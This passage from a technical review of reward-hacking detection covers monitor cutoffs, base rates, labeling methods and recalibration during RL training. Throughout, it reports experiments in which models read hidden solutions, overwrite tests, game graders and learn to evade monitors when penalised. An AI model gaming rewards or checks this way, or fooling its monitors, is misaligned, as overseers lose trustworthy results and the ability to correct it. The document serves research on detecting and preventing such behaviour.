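Conversely, a poor detector can look good where hacks are common. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a monitor read prompts written by an automatic optimizer and flagged those that described a hack. On one set of multiple-choice tasks with hints, it flagged 30 of the 56 prompts that rarely caused hacking, a false-flag rate of 54%. Even so, 95% of the prompts it flagged caused hacking at least a fifth of the time, because nearly all the prompts in that set did.

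### Hacking rates differ with the task and the loophole

The rule uses the base rate for a single prompt, and several experiments suggest that this rate depends on difficulty. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They planted loopholes in text games and wrote programs to record when a model used them. In three of the games, the model could either read a hidden solution file or exploit a bug in the rules. The researchers made Wordle harder by cutting the guesses from six to two, the Tower of Hanoi by adding disks, and a sliding-tile puzzle by shuffling it more.

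Hack rates rose steadily with difficulty for most of the five models and games. Each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs, so the pattern is more reliable than any single rate. The pattern also matches Thaman's results, in which the overall hack rate rose on harder versions of the same tasks and no model's rate fell.

Roth and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the hack across six levels, from a prompt that told the model where the Wordle solution was to an encrypted solution file hidden among decoys. Hack rates fell as the solution became harder to reach. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time at the easiest level and never at any other.

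Even a single model's hack rate can vary greatly with the type of loophole. Across the full benchmark, GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution, but it exploited a planted bug in 28% of its runs. A hack rate measured with one loophole is therefore a poor estimate of the base rate for another.

Harder tasks don't always have higher hack rates, because the hack can become harder too. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on a task they could cheat on, then tested them on other programming problems. All the models cheated less on difficult LeetCode problems than on easier HumanEval ones, probably because cheating successfully was harder on LeetCode. The highest cheating rate on LeetCode was 14% of the programs that passed the visible tests.

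Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write short texts that met listed requirements, and secretly gave extra reward for including the word "silver". The table shows how many training steps it took for half of the responses to contain the word.

| How the model earned the visible reward | Visible reward during training | Steps |
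|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the single easiest check | At the maximum from the start | 47 |
| Pass any one check | At the maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The model learned the hack fastest when the task was nearly impossible, and sooner when it was trivial than when it was moderately hard. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between rewards. The training algorithm learns from differences between responses, so when every response gets the same visible reward, the secret word is the only difference left to learn from.

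The result for trivial tasks may not apply to leaked answers. The word "silver" added reward even to a perfect response, but a leaked answer adds no reward for a model that already solves the prompt every time. With that kind of loophole, hacking should mainly be a problem on hard prompts.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found the same trend in a more realistic setting. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could overwrite the tests, and repeated each run ten times. The model learned to hack in every run on the hardest dataset, where it initially solved 20% of problems. On the easiest dataset, where it initially solved 49%, it learned to hack in 60% of runs, about 70 steps later.

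One possible reason is that repeated failure changes the model's internal state. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found an activation pattern in three models that grew stronger as failures accumulated on difficult or impossible coding tasks, and in the turns before a hack. A detector might use this pattern to update the base rate during a task. In GPT-OSS, however, the pattern did not differ between hacking runs and honest runs that failed, so for that model it would mostly indicate that the task was going badly.

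Hacks can also be concentrated in a few prompts. When Jiang and colleagues removed the sentences that permitted shortcuts from one of their prompts, the model took shortcuts in 37 of 4,000 attempts (0.9%). All 37 were on 10 of the 125 problems. Each problem had 32 attempts, so the rate was about 12% on those ten and zero on the rest.

Suppose the base rate in the two-prompt example is 2% on the easy prompt and 30% on the hard one, and missed cases are still weighted nine times as heavily as false flags. The cutoffs that minimize the total weighted error are then 0.79 and 0.53. On the easy prompt, moving the cutoff from 0.725 to 0.79 reduces that total from 123 to 77 per 1,000 responses. On the hard prompt, changing the cutoff reduces it by about 1, because the two groups of scores are so far apart that almost any cutoff between them works.

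Operators should focus their base-rate estimates on prompts where honest and hacked scores overlap. Estimating a separate rate for each prompt is difficult because even finding no hacks in 32 attempts is still compatible with a true rate of about 9%. Pooling prompts with similar difficulty and the same kind of loophole is usually more realistic.

### What the errors cost in practice

The penalties F and M depend on what happens to a flagged response. Wong and colleagues generated 256 responses per step for 400 steps, or 102,400 in all. If nearly all of these were honest, a 5% false-flag rate would produce about 5,000 false flags. Discarding them from training would be a small loss, but having a person check them at ten minutes each would take about 850 hours.

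False flags do little harm when flagged responses are simply discarded, so the cutoff should be set to catch more hacks even if it also produces more false flags. Wong and colleagues recommend this for monitors used in training generally. In one of their tests, a language model checked biographies for invented facts, and its original cutoff did not reduce the hacking. A more sensitive cutoff, a stronger monitor and an easier dataset together eliminated it, and the cutoff and the stronger monitor were both essential.

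False flags from an effort score remove the quickest honest responses, mostly from easy prompts, so the model may learn to take longer on simple work. Missed cases are more harmful than they seem, because training reinforces them. In Prime Intellect's experiments, a word that initially appeared in 0.16% of responses appeared in 48% after 100 steps.

Penalizing a response has a stronger effect than discarding it, and also does more harm when the flag is wrong. What matters is whether hacking still pays. In the programming task used by Wong and colleagues, a passing program earned 3 points, code that compiled earned another 0.5, and a flag cost 3. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, regardless of the response, a hack earns on average

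3 + 0.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25,

so honest work pays better. In general, when the penalty equals the reward for passing, hacking stops paying if

share of hacks caught − share of honest responses flagged > share of honest attempts that fail.

This condition doesn't include the base rate, so a penalty can be worth applying even before the model has hacked, when the cost rule for single responses would produce almost no flags.

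The condition is hardest to meet on difficult prompts, where most honest attempts fail. In the two-prompt example, the single cutoff of 0.724 catches 89.6% of hacks on the hard prompt and flags almost no honest responses. Hacking would still be the better choice if the model solved that prompt less than about 10% of the time. The cutoff of 0.55 catches nearly every hack and makes honest work better at any success rate above 0.3%.

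Jiang and colleagues varied the penalty while training a model whose prompt permitted shortcuts. Without a penalty, 82% of passing solutions were cheats. The share was 81% when the maximum penalty was half the reward for passing, 30% when it equaled the reward, and 3% when it was ten times the reward. A small penalty fails because a shortcut that the detector catches can still earn more than an honest failure.

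Large penalties also reward the model for fooling the detector. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, a strong penalty proportional to the monitor's score led 40% of runs to produce almost only wrong answers. Discarding flagged responses prevented the model from shifting its activations to evade a probe, but the model still found hacks that the probe had never detected. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) built monitors' scores into the training objective, and by step 720 none of those monitors flagged known hacks at their original cutoffs.

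When flags go to a reviewer, the reviewer spends time on correct flags as well as false ones. If a review takes 10 minutes and finding a hack is worth 100 minutes of work, reviewing is worthwhile when the probability of a hack is above 10%. The net benefit of finding a hack is then 90 minutes, nine times the 10 minutes lost to a false flag, which is the ratio in the example. With the example's cutoffs, reviewers spend about 15 minutes per hack found at a 10% base rate and 66 minutes at a 1% base rate.

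When the reviewer's time is fixed, as it often is, the operator can send the responses with the highest probabilities first until the time runs out. When the reviewer confirms a hack, it makes sense to check the rest of that session next. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory carried over between games, and a model that had hacked once almost always did so again.

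An audit of a whole run asks whether hacking is happening at all, so it can tolerate many wrong flags on single responses. At a 1% base rate, the example's cutoffs produce about 624 flags in 10,000 responses, compared with 535 if every response is honest. The difference is about four standard deviations if responses are independent, which is strong evidence of hacking even though only 15% of the flags are correct. The operator can estimate the hack rate as

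(share flagged − false-flag rate) / (share of hacks caught − false-flag rate),

which gives (0.0624 − 0.0535) / (0.9465 − 0.0535), or about 1%.

This is only as accurate as the estimate of the false-flag rate. If that rate were 6.2% instead of 5.3%, a run with no cheating would produce about the same number of flags. A false alarm may stop an expensive training run, while a missed case may let a company release a model that has learned to cheat. An auditor therefore needs a precise false-flag rate, measured on clean prompts mixed in the same proportions as in the run.

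### Why detectors report hits at a fixed false-flag rate

Someone publishing a detector doesn't know how common hacks will be in its users' data or how serious each kind of error will be for them. Precision and F1 both change with the share of hacks in the test set, so they don't carry over to a training run where hacks are much rarer. The share of hacks caught at a stated false-flag rate should still hold there if the responses are similar, and each user can then calculate precision from their own base rate.

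AUC doesn't depend on the base rate either, but it averages over every possible cutoff, including ones that flag half the honest responses. Two detectors can have nearly the same AUC and differ greatly at the cutoffs people would use. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes a small model trained on transcripts of agents doing command-line tasks. On 690 test transcripts, the model caught 83% of hacks at a 5% false-flag rate, with an AUC of 0.947.

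A comparison with GPT-5.4 used 442 of those transcripts, leaving out agents that had been told to hack but hadn't. The small model's AUC was only slightly higher (0.965 versus 0.951), but at a 5% false-flag rate it caught 91% of hacks, while GPT-5.4 caught 71%.

About a third of the 690 transcripts were hacks, so 89% of the small model's flags would be correct in that set. If only 1% were hacks, about 14% of its flags would be correct. A 5% false-flag rate is too high for many uses, so some researchers also report results at lower rates. The next table uses Jiang and colleagues' results for their best combined detector, with one cutoff for all problems. The last column assumes a 1% base rate.

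| False-flag rate | Hacks caught | Share of flags that are real hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 17% |
| 1% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91.8% | 90% |

For this detector, giving up 8% of the hacks makes most flags trustworthy. Other detectors do much worse at strict cutoffs. On problems with editable tests, a simpler detector in the same study caught 89% of hacks at a 5% false-flag rate but only 41% at 0.1%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) similarly found that several detectors for malicious instructions hidden in text ranked prompts reasonably well overall but performed poorly when few false flags were allowed.

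A cutoff chosen for a fixed false-flag rate is also only guaranteed to give that rate on the data used to set it. Jiang and colleagues chose cutoffs that flagged 1% of honest attempts on their main test set. On new attempts from prompts that didn't encourage shortcuts, the same cutoffs flagged 0.1–0.4% of honest attempts when the tests were read-only and 1.5–3.0% when the model could edit them. A user who expects 1% could get less than half as many false flags as planned, or up to three times as many.

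## Testing the cutoffs and keeping them valid during training

To measure a detector's errors, a tester has to identify the hacked responses without using the effort score being tested.

### Where true labels come from

When the loophole is a leaked answer, a tester can swap the leaked answer for a wrong one and see whether the model still succeeds, as Wang and colleagues did. They consider this a stricter test than deleting the leaked answer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) uses a similar comparison, with and without a hint, to label each example by whether the model relied on the hint.

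The model has to answer again, so the label belongs to the new response. Suppose a model ignores the leak and solves a problem honestly 60% of the time. A single new attempt fails 40% of the time, and each failure would mislabel an honest success as a hack. If the tester requires five new attempts to all fail, the mislabeling drops to about 1%. Checking whether the new answers match the planted one also helps, since an honest mistake rarely would. But a model that could have solved the problem may still use the planted answer, and this method can't distinguish it from a model that always copies.

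When the fault is in the scoring, the tester can repair the grader and score the same response again. But labeling every response that now fails as a hack mislabels some honest mistakes. For example, a model might work through a whole problem, make a sign error and answer −6, which a faulty checker that accepts negative numbers will reward. That response would be labeled a hack, so a detector that correctly doesn't flag it would appear to have missed one. Repairing the grader doesn't help identify leaked answers, because a correct answer passes whether or not the model copied it.

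Repairing a grader for programs is harder, because no set of tests covers everything. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents hard programming problems and held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, nine submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Four were legitimate attempts, three were heuristics that fit the tests without solving the general problem, and only two were hacks. Three other heuristics passed all the hidden tests.

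*Countdown-Code* therefore requires more evidence of a hack than a visible pass and a hidden failure, and uses a second model to look for values copied from the tests. *SimHack* (2026) has a stricter rule for one of its loopholes, counting a program as a hack only if it passes every example in the prompt and none of the hidden tests. This rule avoids flagging honest code that fails on a few edge cases, but it also misses programs that hard-code some cases and solve others. Gabor and colleagues report that agents often write such programs.

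Roth and colleagues avoid these judgments by planting loopholes in their games and having a program record every use. The labels are exact for those loopholes but don't cover any others. The original game must also have no bugs, and a model may open the hidden solution file while exploring rather than cheating.

An audit of a whole run needs a different label, the step at which hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model against a language-model judge and added a bonus for a known bias, such as one toward responses that praise themselves. They recorded the score with and without the bonus to see when the two diverged. Six of their eight runs produced hacking. The starting point depended on how much divergence they required, so they gave it as a range. The range was steps 478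 to 492 in one run but steps 301 to 443 in another, so it is unclear whether an alarm at step 400 of the second run would be early or late.

### Why the test needs honest failures

If a test set contains only hacks and correct answers, a detector that merely recognizes wrong answers will look excellent. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a test to separate detecting hacks from recognizing wrong answers. In it, an agent must match orders with delivery records and sees a score equal to the share of orders on its list marked complete. It can cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete without evidence.

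A program labels an episode by replaying the agent's actions, undoing any manipulation and recalculating the score. Three scripted episodes show why this is necessary.

| What the agent did | Visible score | Share of orders correct | Score with manipulation undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on all six orders, made mistakes in three | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Finished three orders, marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
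| Finished three orders, removed the other three | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gap between the visible score and real progress is the same in all three episodes, although the agent in the first was honest.

The main test used 60 episodes from an agent running Llama 3.1 8B, including 14 attempted exploits, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. One monitor was the same Llama model, and the other was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is much better at the task itself. Kezendirane tried a narrow prompt that defined manipulation as the two known tricks and a broad one that defined it by its effect on the score.

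| Monitor and prompt | Exploits caught | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, narrow | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 |
| Llama, broad | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 |
| Gemini, narrow | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 |
| Gemini, broad | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 |

With Llama, changing the prompt traded false flags for missed hacks, much as moving a cutoff would. Gemini separated exploits from honest failures better, but 14 exploits are too few to say by how much.

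Nine honest successes are also too few to show whether Llama was flagging failures in particular or flagging everything. A second study, with a smaller agent, had 162 honest failures and 113 honest successes. With the narrow prompt, Llama flagged 48% of the failures and 35% of the successes. With the broad prompt, it flagged 30% of the failures and 26% of the successes. So most of its false flags had little to do with failure, and a test without honest successes would not have shown this.

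If a detector scores only rewarded responses, the honest failures that matter are mistakes the grader accepted, like the answer of −6 or a program that misses an edge case. All the honest responses in Wang and colleagues' tests had passed the check that the hacked ones failed, so their results don't show how TRACE treats such mistakes.

A test should also include a loophole that the detector's designers didn't have in mind. Kezendirane scripted 25 episodes in which the agent added orders to its list and completed them to raise its score. Gemini usually described this correctly but never flagged it. Llama flagged all 25, but its explanations described actions that had not happened.

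### What the training record cannot show

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no method can guarantee finding hacks from the training record alone. This matters because labels are expensive, and an operator might want to do without them. In their setup, a grader accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, and the accepted wrong responses are the hacks. The training record contains the prompts, responses and rewards, the model's parameters, and anything calculable from these.

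Suppose a prompt asks for a number whose square is 25, and the grader accepts both 5 and −5. The answer −5 is a hack if the designers wanted the side length of a square, but neither answer is a hack if they wanted any such number. The training algorithm uses only the grader's verdict, so with the same random choices it produces the same responses, rewards and updates in both cases. A monitor that uses only this record must flag both cases or neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

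Even if we know that some hacks exist, and for any accepted response, some assignment of correct and incorrect labels fits the record and makes the monitor wrong at least half the time.

This result applies to effort scores too. A TRACE score comes from the model, its responses and the training reward, and the proof also covers extra queries to the grader, such as those for forced answers. The score alone contains no information about whether an accepted answer is correct.

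An effort-based detector also assumes that honest work on the prompt takes a certain amount of reasoning. Moya and colleagues accept that knowledge of the task can rule out some of the possible labels, in which case their proof no longer applies. Clean prompts can provide evidence for the assumption, but only if the operator is right that they contain no loophole. The assumption can also fail on a particular response, for instance when a model finds a quick, honest method.

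An audit directly establishes whether an accepted response is correct, for example by having a person check it. Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace digits in a sequence, with a grader that checked only the last two. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% were correct.

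Detecting a problem takes fewer audits than correcting it. If 10% of accepted responses are hacks, 50 random audits have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% are hacks, the chance is about 40%.

### A test protocol

A fair comparison of a single cutoff with per-prompt cutoffs could run as follows.

1. Group the prompts by source, such as a textbook or an olympiad archive, and set aside at least one whole source.
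2. Use the other sources to make every design choice, including the quantile, the difficulty bands and the amount of pooling.
3. On the source set aside, fit the per-prompt cutoffs to clean responses, as in a real run. Then collect new responses for the test.
4. Label the hacks, honest successes and honest failures.
5. Report false flags and missed hacks in each difficulty band, with intervals.
6. Adjust both kinds of cutoff to give the same average false-flag rate, and compare how many hacks they miss.

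Setting aside a whole source matters because a detector can learn a source's formatting and repeated templates. Quan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to detect hacks. Its AUROC was 0.997 when the test data came from the same sources as the training data, but averaged 0.895 on sources left out of training. On one of those sources, training lowered the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.729. They also chose the cutoff without using the omitted source, which is just as important here.

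Per-prompt cutoffs complicate this, because fitting a cutoff to a prompt requires using that prompt. The fitting can use clean responses to the prompt, since an operator would have them in practice, but not hacked responses or labels.

The intervals should reflect the number of prompts as well as the number of responses. Suppose a band has 20 prompts with 10 honest responses each, and the detector flags 10 of the 200 responses. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the false-flag rate is about 3% to 9%. If all 10 flags are on one prompt, the evidence is closer to 1 flagged prompt in 20, and the interval is about 1% to 24%. Resampling whole prompts instead of single responses accounts for this clustering.

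Step 6 prevents a rule from looking better just because it allows more false flags. The table uses the earlier example of an easy and a hard prompt to compare the single cutoff of 0.724 with two rules that allow more false flags.

| Rule | Average false flags | Hacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff of 0.724 | 5.3% | 10.4% |
| 10% quantile for each prompt | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| Single cutoff of 0.684 | 10.0% | 4.9% |

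When both methods allow the same number of false flags, the single cutoff misses slightly fewer hacks than per-prompt quantiles. The quantiles seem to halve the missed hacks only when they are allowed more false flags than the single cutoff. The cost rule would do better than either, so the protocol should include it if the operator has enough hacked examples to apply it.

### Why cutoffs go out of date

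A cutoff that passes the test can still fail later, because training changes the scores of honest responses. One cause is overthinking, which means continuing to write after reaching the answer. Suppose a model needs 3,000 tokens to reach an answer and writes 4,000 in all. The answer becomes available at 75% of the reasoning, which gives a TRACE score of 0.375 with the five cuts used earlier. If training teaches the model to write 8,000 tokens, it still needs 3,000 to reach the answer, but that point is now at 37.5% of the reasoning. The score rises to 0.625, which wrongly suggests that the model made much less effort.

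As the model improves, honest responses also score higher, but the increase varies by prompt. A problem that needed most of the reasoning at the start of training may later need very little, while the score for a sum the model could always do stays the same. The difficulty bands go out of date too, so the operator should re-sort the prompts by the current model's failure rate on clean copies.

Penalizing flagged responses may also teach the model to avoid the flag. Wong and colleagues found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts its accuracy during training.

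Some detectors can stay accurate during training without being updated. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu built a monitor from a model's activations before reinforcement learning and left it unchanged. After 360 training steps, the monitor flagged every hacked response in a set of 553 and wrongly flagged 14 others, 10 of which contained reasoning about an exploit. This monitor detects signs of hacking rather than low effort, so longer answers and easier problems probably affect it less. The training also didn't penalize the model for being flagged.

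### Recalibrating on clean prompts

Wang and colleagues suggest comparing the trained model with the initial policy on clean prompts to measure how much overthinking has raised the scores, but haven't tried it. These prompts should stay out of training, or the model may memorize them.

Suppose overthinking raises the average for honest responses by 0.08 on both prompts in the two-prompt example, to 0.68 on the easy prompt and 0.33 on the hard one. Hacked responses stay at 0.85 because they are already close to the maximum.

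| | Old cutoffs | Cutoffs raised by 0.08 | New midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoffs (easy, hard) | 0.725, 0.55 | 0.805, 0.63 | 0.765, 0.59 |
| False flags, easy prompt | 32.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| False flags, hard prompt | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Hacks missed, easy prompt | 10.6% | 32.6% | 19.8% |
| Hacks missed, hard prompt | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

Raising the cutoffs by 0.08 restores the old false-flag rates, but the detector now misses a third of the hacks on the easy prompt. Honest and hacked scores on that prompt have moved closer together, so no cutoff can separate them as well as before. On the hard prompt, the scores are still far enough apart for the higher cutoff to work.

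The operator should measure the shift separately in each difficulty band. If growing ability raised the hard prompt's average by 0.20 and left the easy prompt's unchanged, the average shift across the two would be 0.10. Adding 0.10 to both cutoffs would suit the hard prompt but would raise the share of hacks missed on the easy prompt from 10.6% to about 40%.

A modest clean set is enough to measure these shifts. Suppose a band has 40 clean prompts, and each model gives 10 rewarded responses to each. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 within a prompt and the shift has a standard deviation of 0.05 between prompts, the standard error of the average shift is about 0.011, so a shift of 0.08 would be clearly detectable.

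Before changing the cutoffs, the operator should find out why the clean scores rose. It helps to count the tokens the model needs before its answer becomes available. If the model is overthinking, this count stays about the same while the total length grows. If the model has become more capable, the count falls, and the model should also solve more problems under a trusted grader. If the count drops to almost zero on hard prompts, the supposedly clean prompts may contain an unnoticed loophole.

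### When to refit and when to stop

Refitting is safe when scores on the monitored prompts have risen by about as much as scores on clean prompts of similar difficulty, and the operator can explain the rise. If the monitored scores have risen more, refitting to them would build the hacks into the baseline. The quantity to watch is

unexplained shift = rise on monitored prompts − rise on clean prompts.

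Suppose the average on the hard monitored prompts rises from 0.25 to 0.45, while the average on matching clean prompts rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The unexplained shift is 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12. Hacked responses average 0.85 and honest ones now average 0.33, a gap of 0.52. Hacking could therefore explain the shift if about 23% (0.12/0.52) of the rewarded responses are hacks.

If both rises have a standard error of 0.011, their difference has a standard error of about 0.015. A reasonable rule is to pause the run when the unexplained shift in any band or source exceeds three standard errors, or 0.045 here. A shift of that size corresponds to hacks in about 9% of responses on the hard prompts and about 26% on the easy prompts, where the gap is now only 0.17. The operator should therefore rely more on audits for easy prompts.

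The run should also stop if the training reward keeps rising while audited correctness falls, regardless of the effort scores. Checks must be frequent because hacking can spread quickly once it starts. In five of the six runs in which Wang, Hao and colleagues saw hacking, the rate of the targeted behavior rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. Checking about every 20 steps would leave time to react.

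After pausing, the operator can audit a random sample of rewarded responses from the affected band. If 23% of those responses were hacks, a sample of 20 would include none only about once in 200 times. If the operator finds hacks, they should fix the loophole before changing the cutoffs. If they find none, the clean prompts probably don't match the monitored ones well enough, and the operator should choose better matches before refitting.

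Comparing responses from different stages of training helps show when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late responses and then narrows down the starting point. It detected hacking in all six runs and was off by an average of 20 steps, while monitors that read each step separately missed three of the runs. That is accurate enough to choose an earlier version of the model to restart from, with some margin for error.
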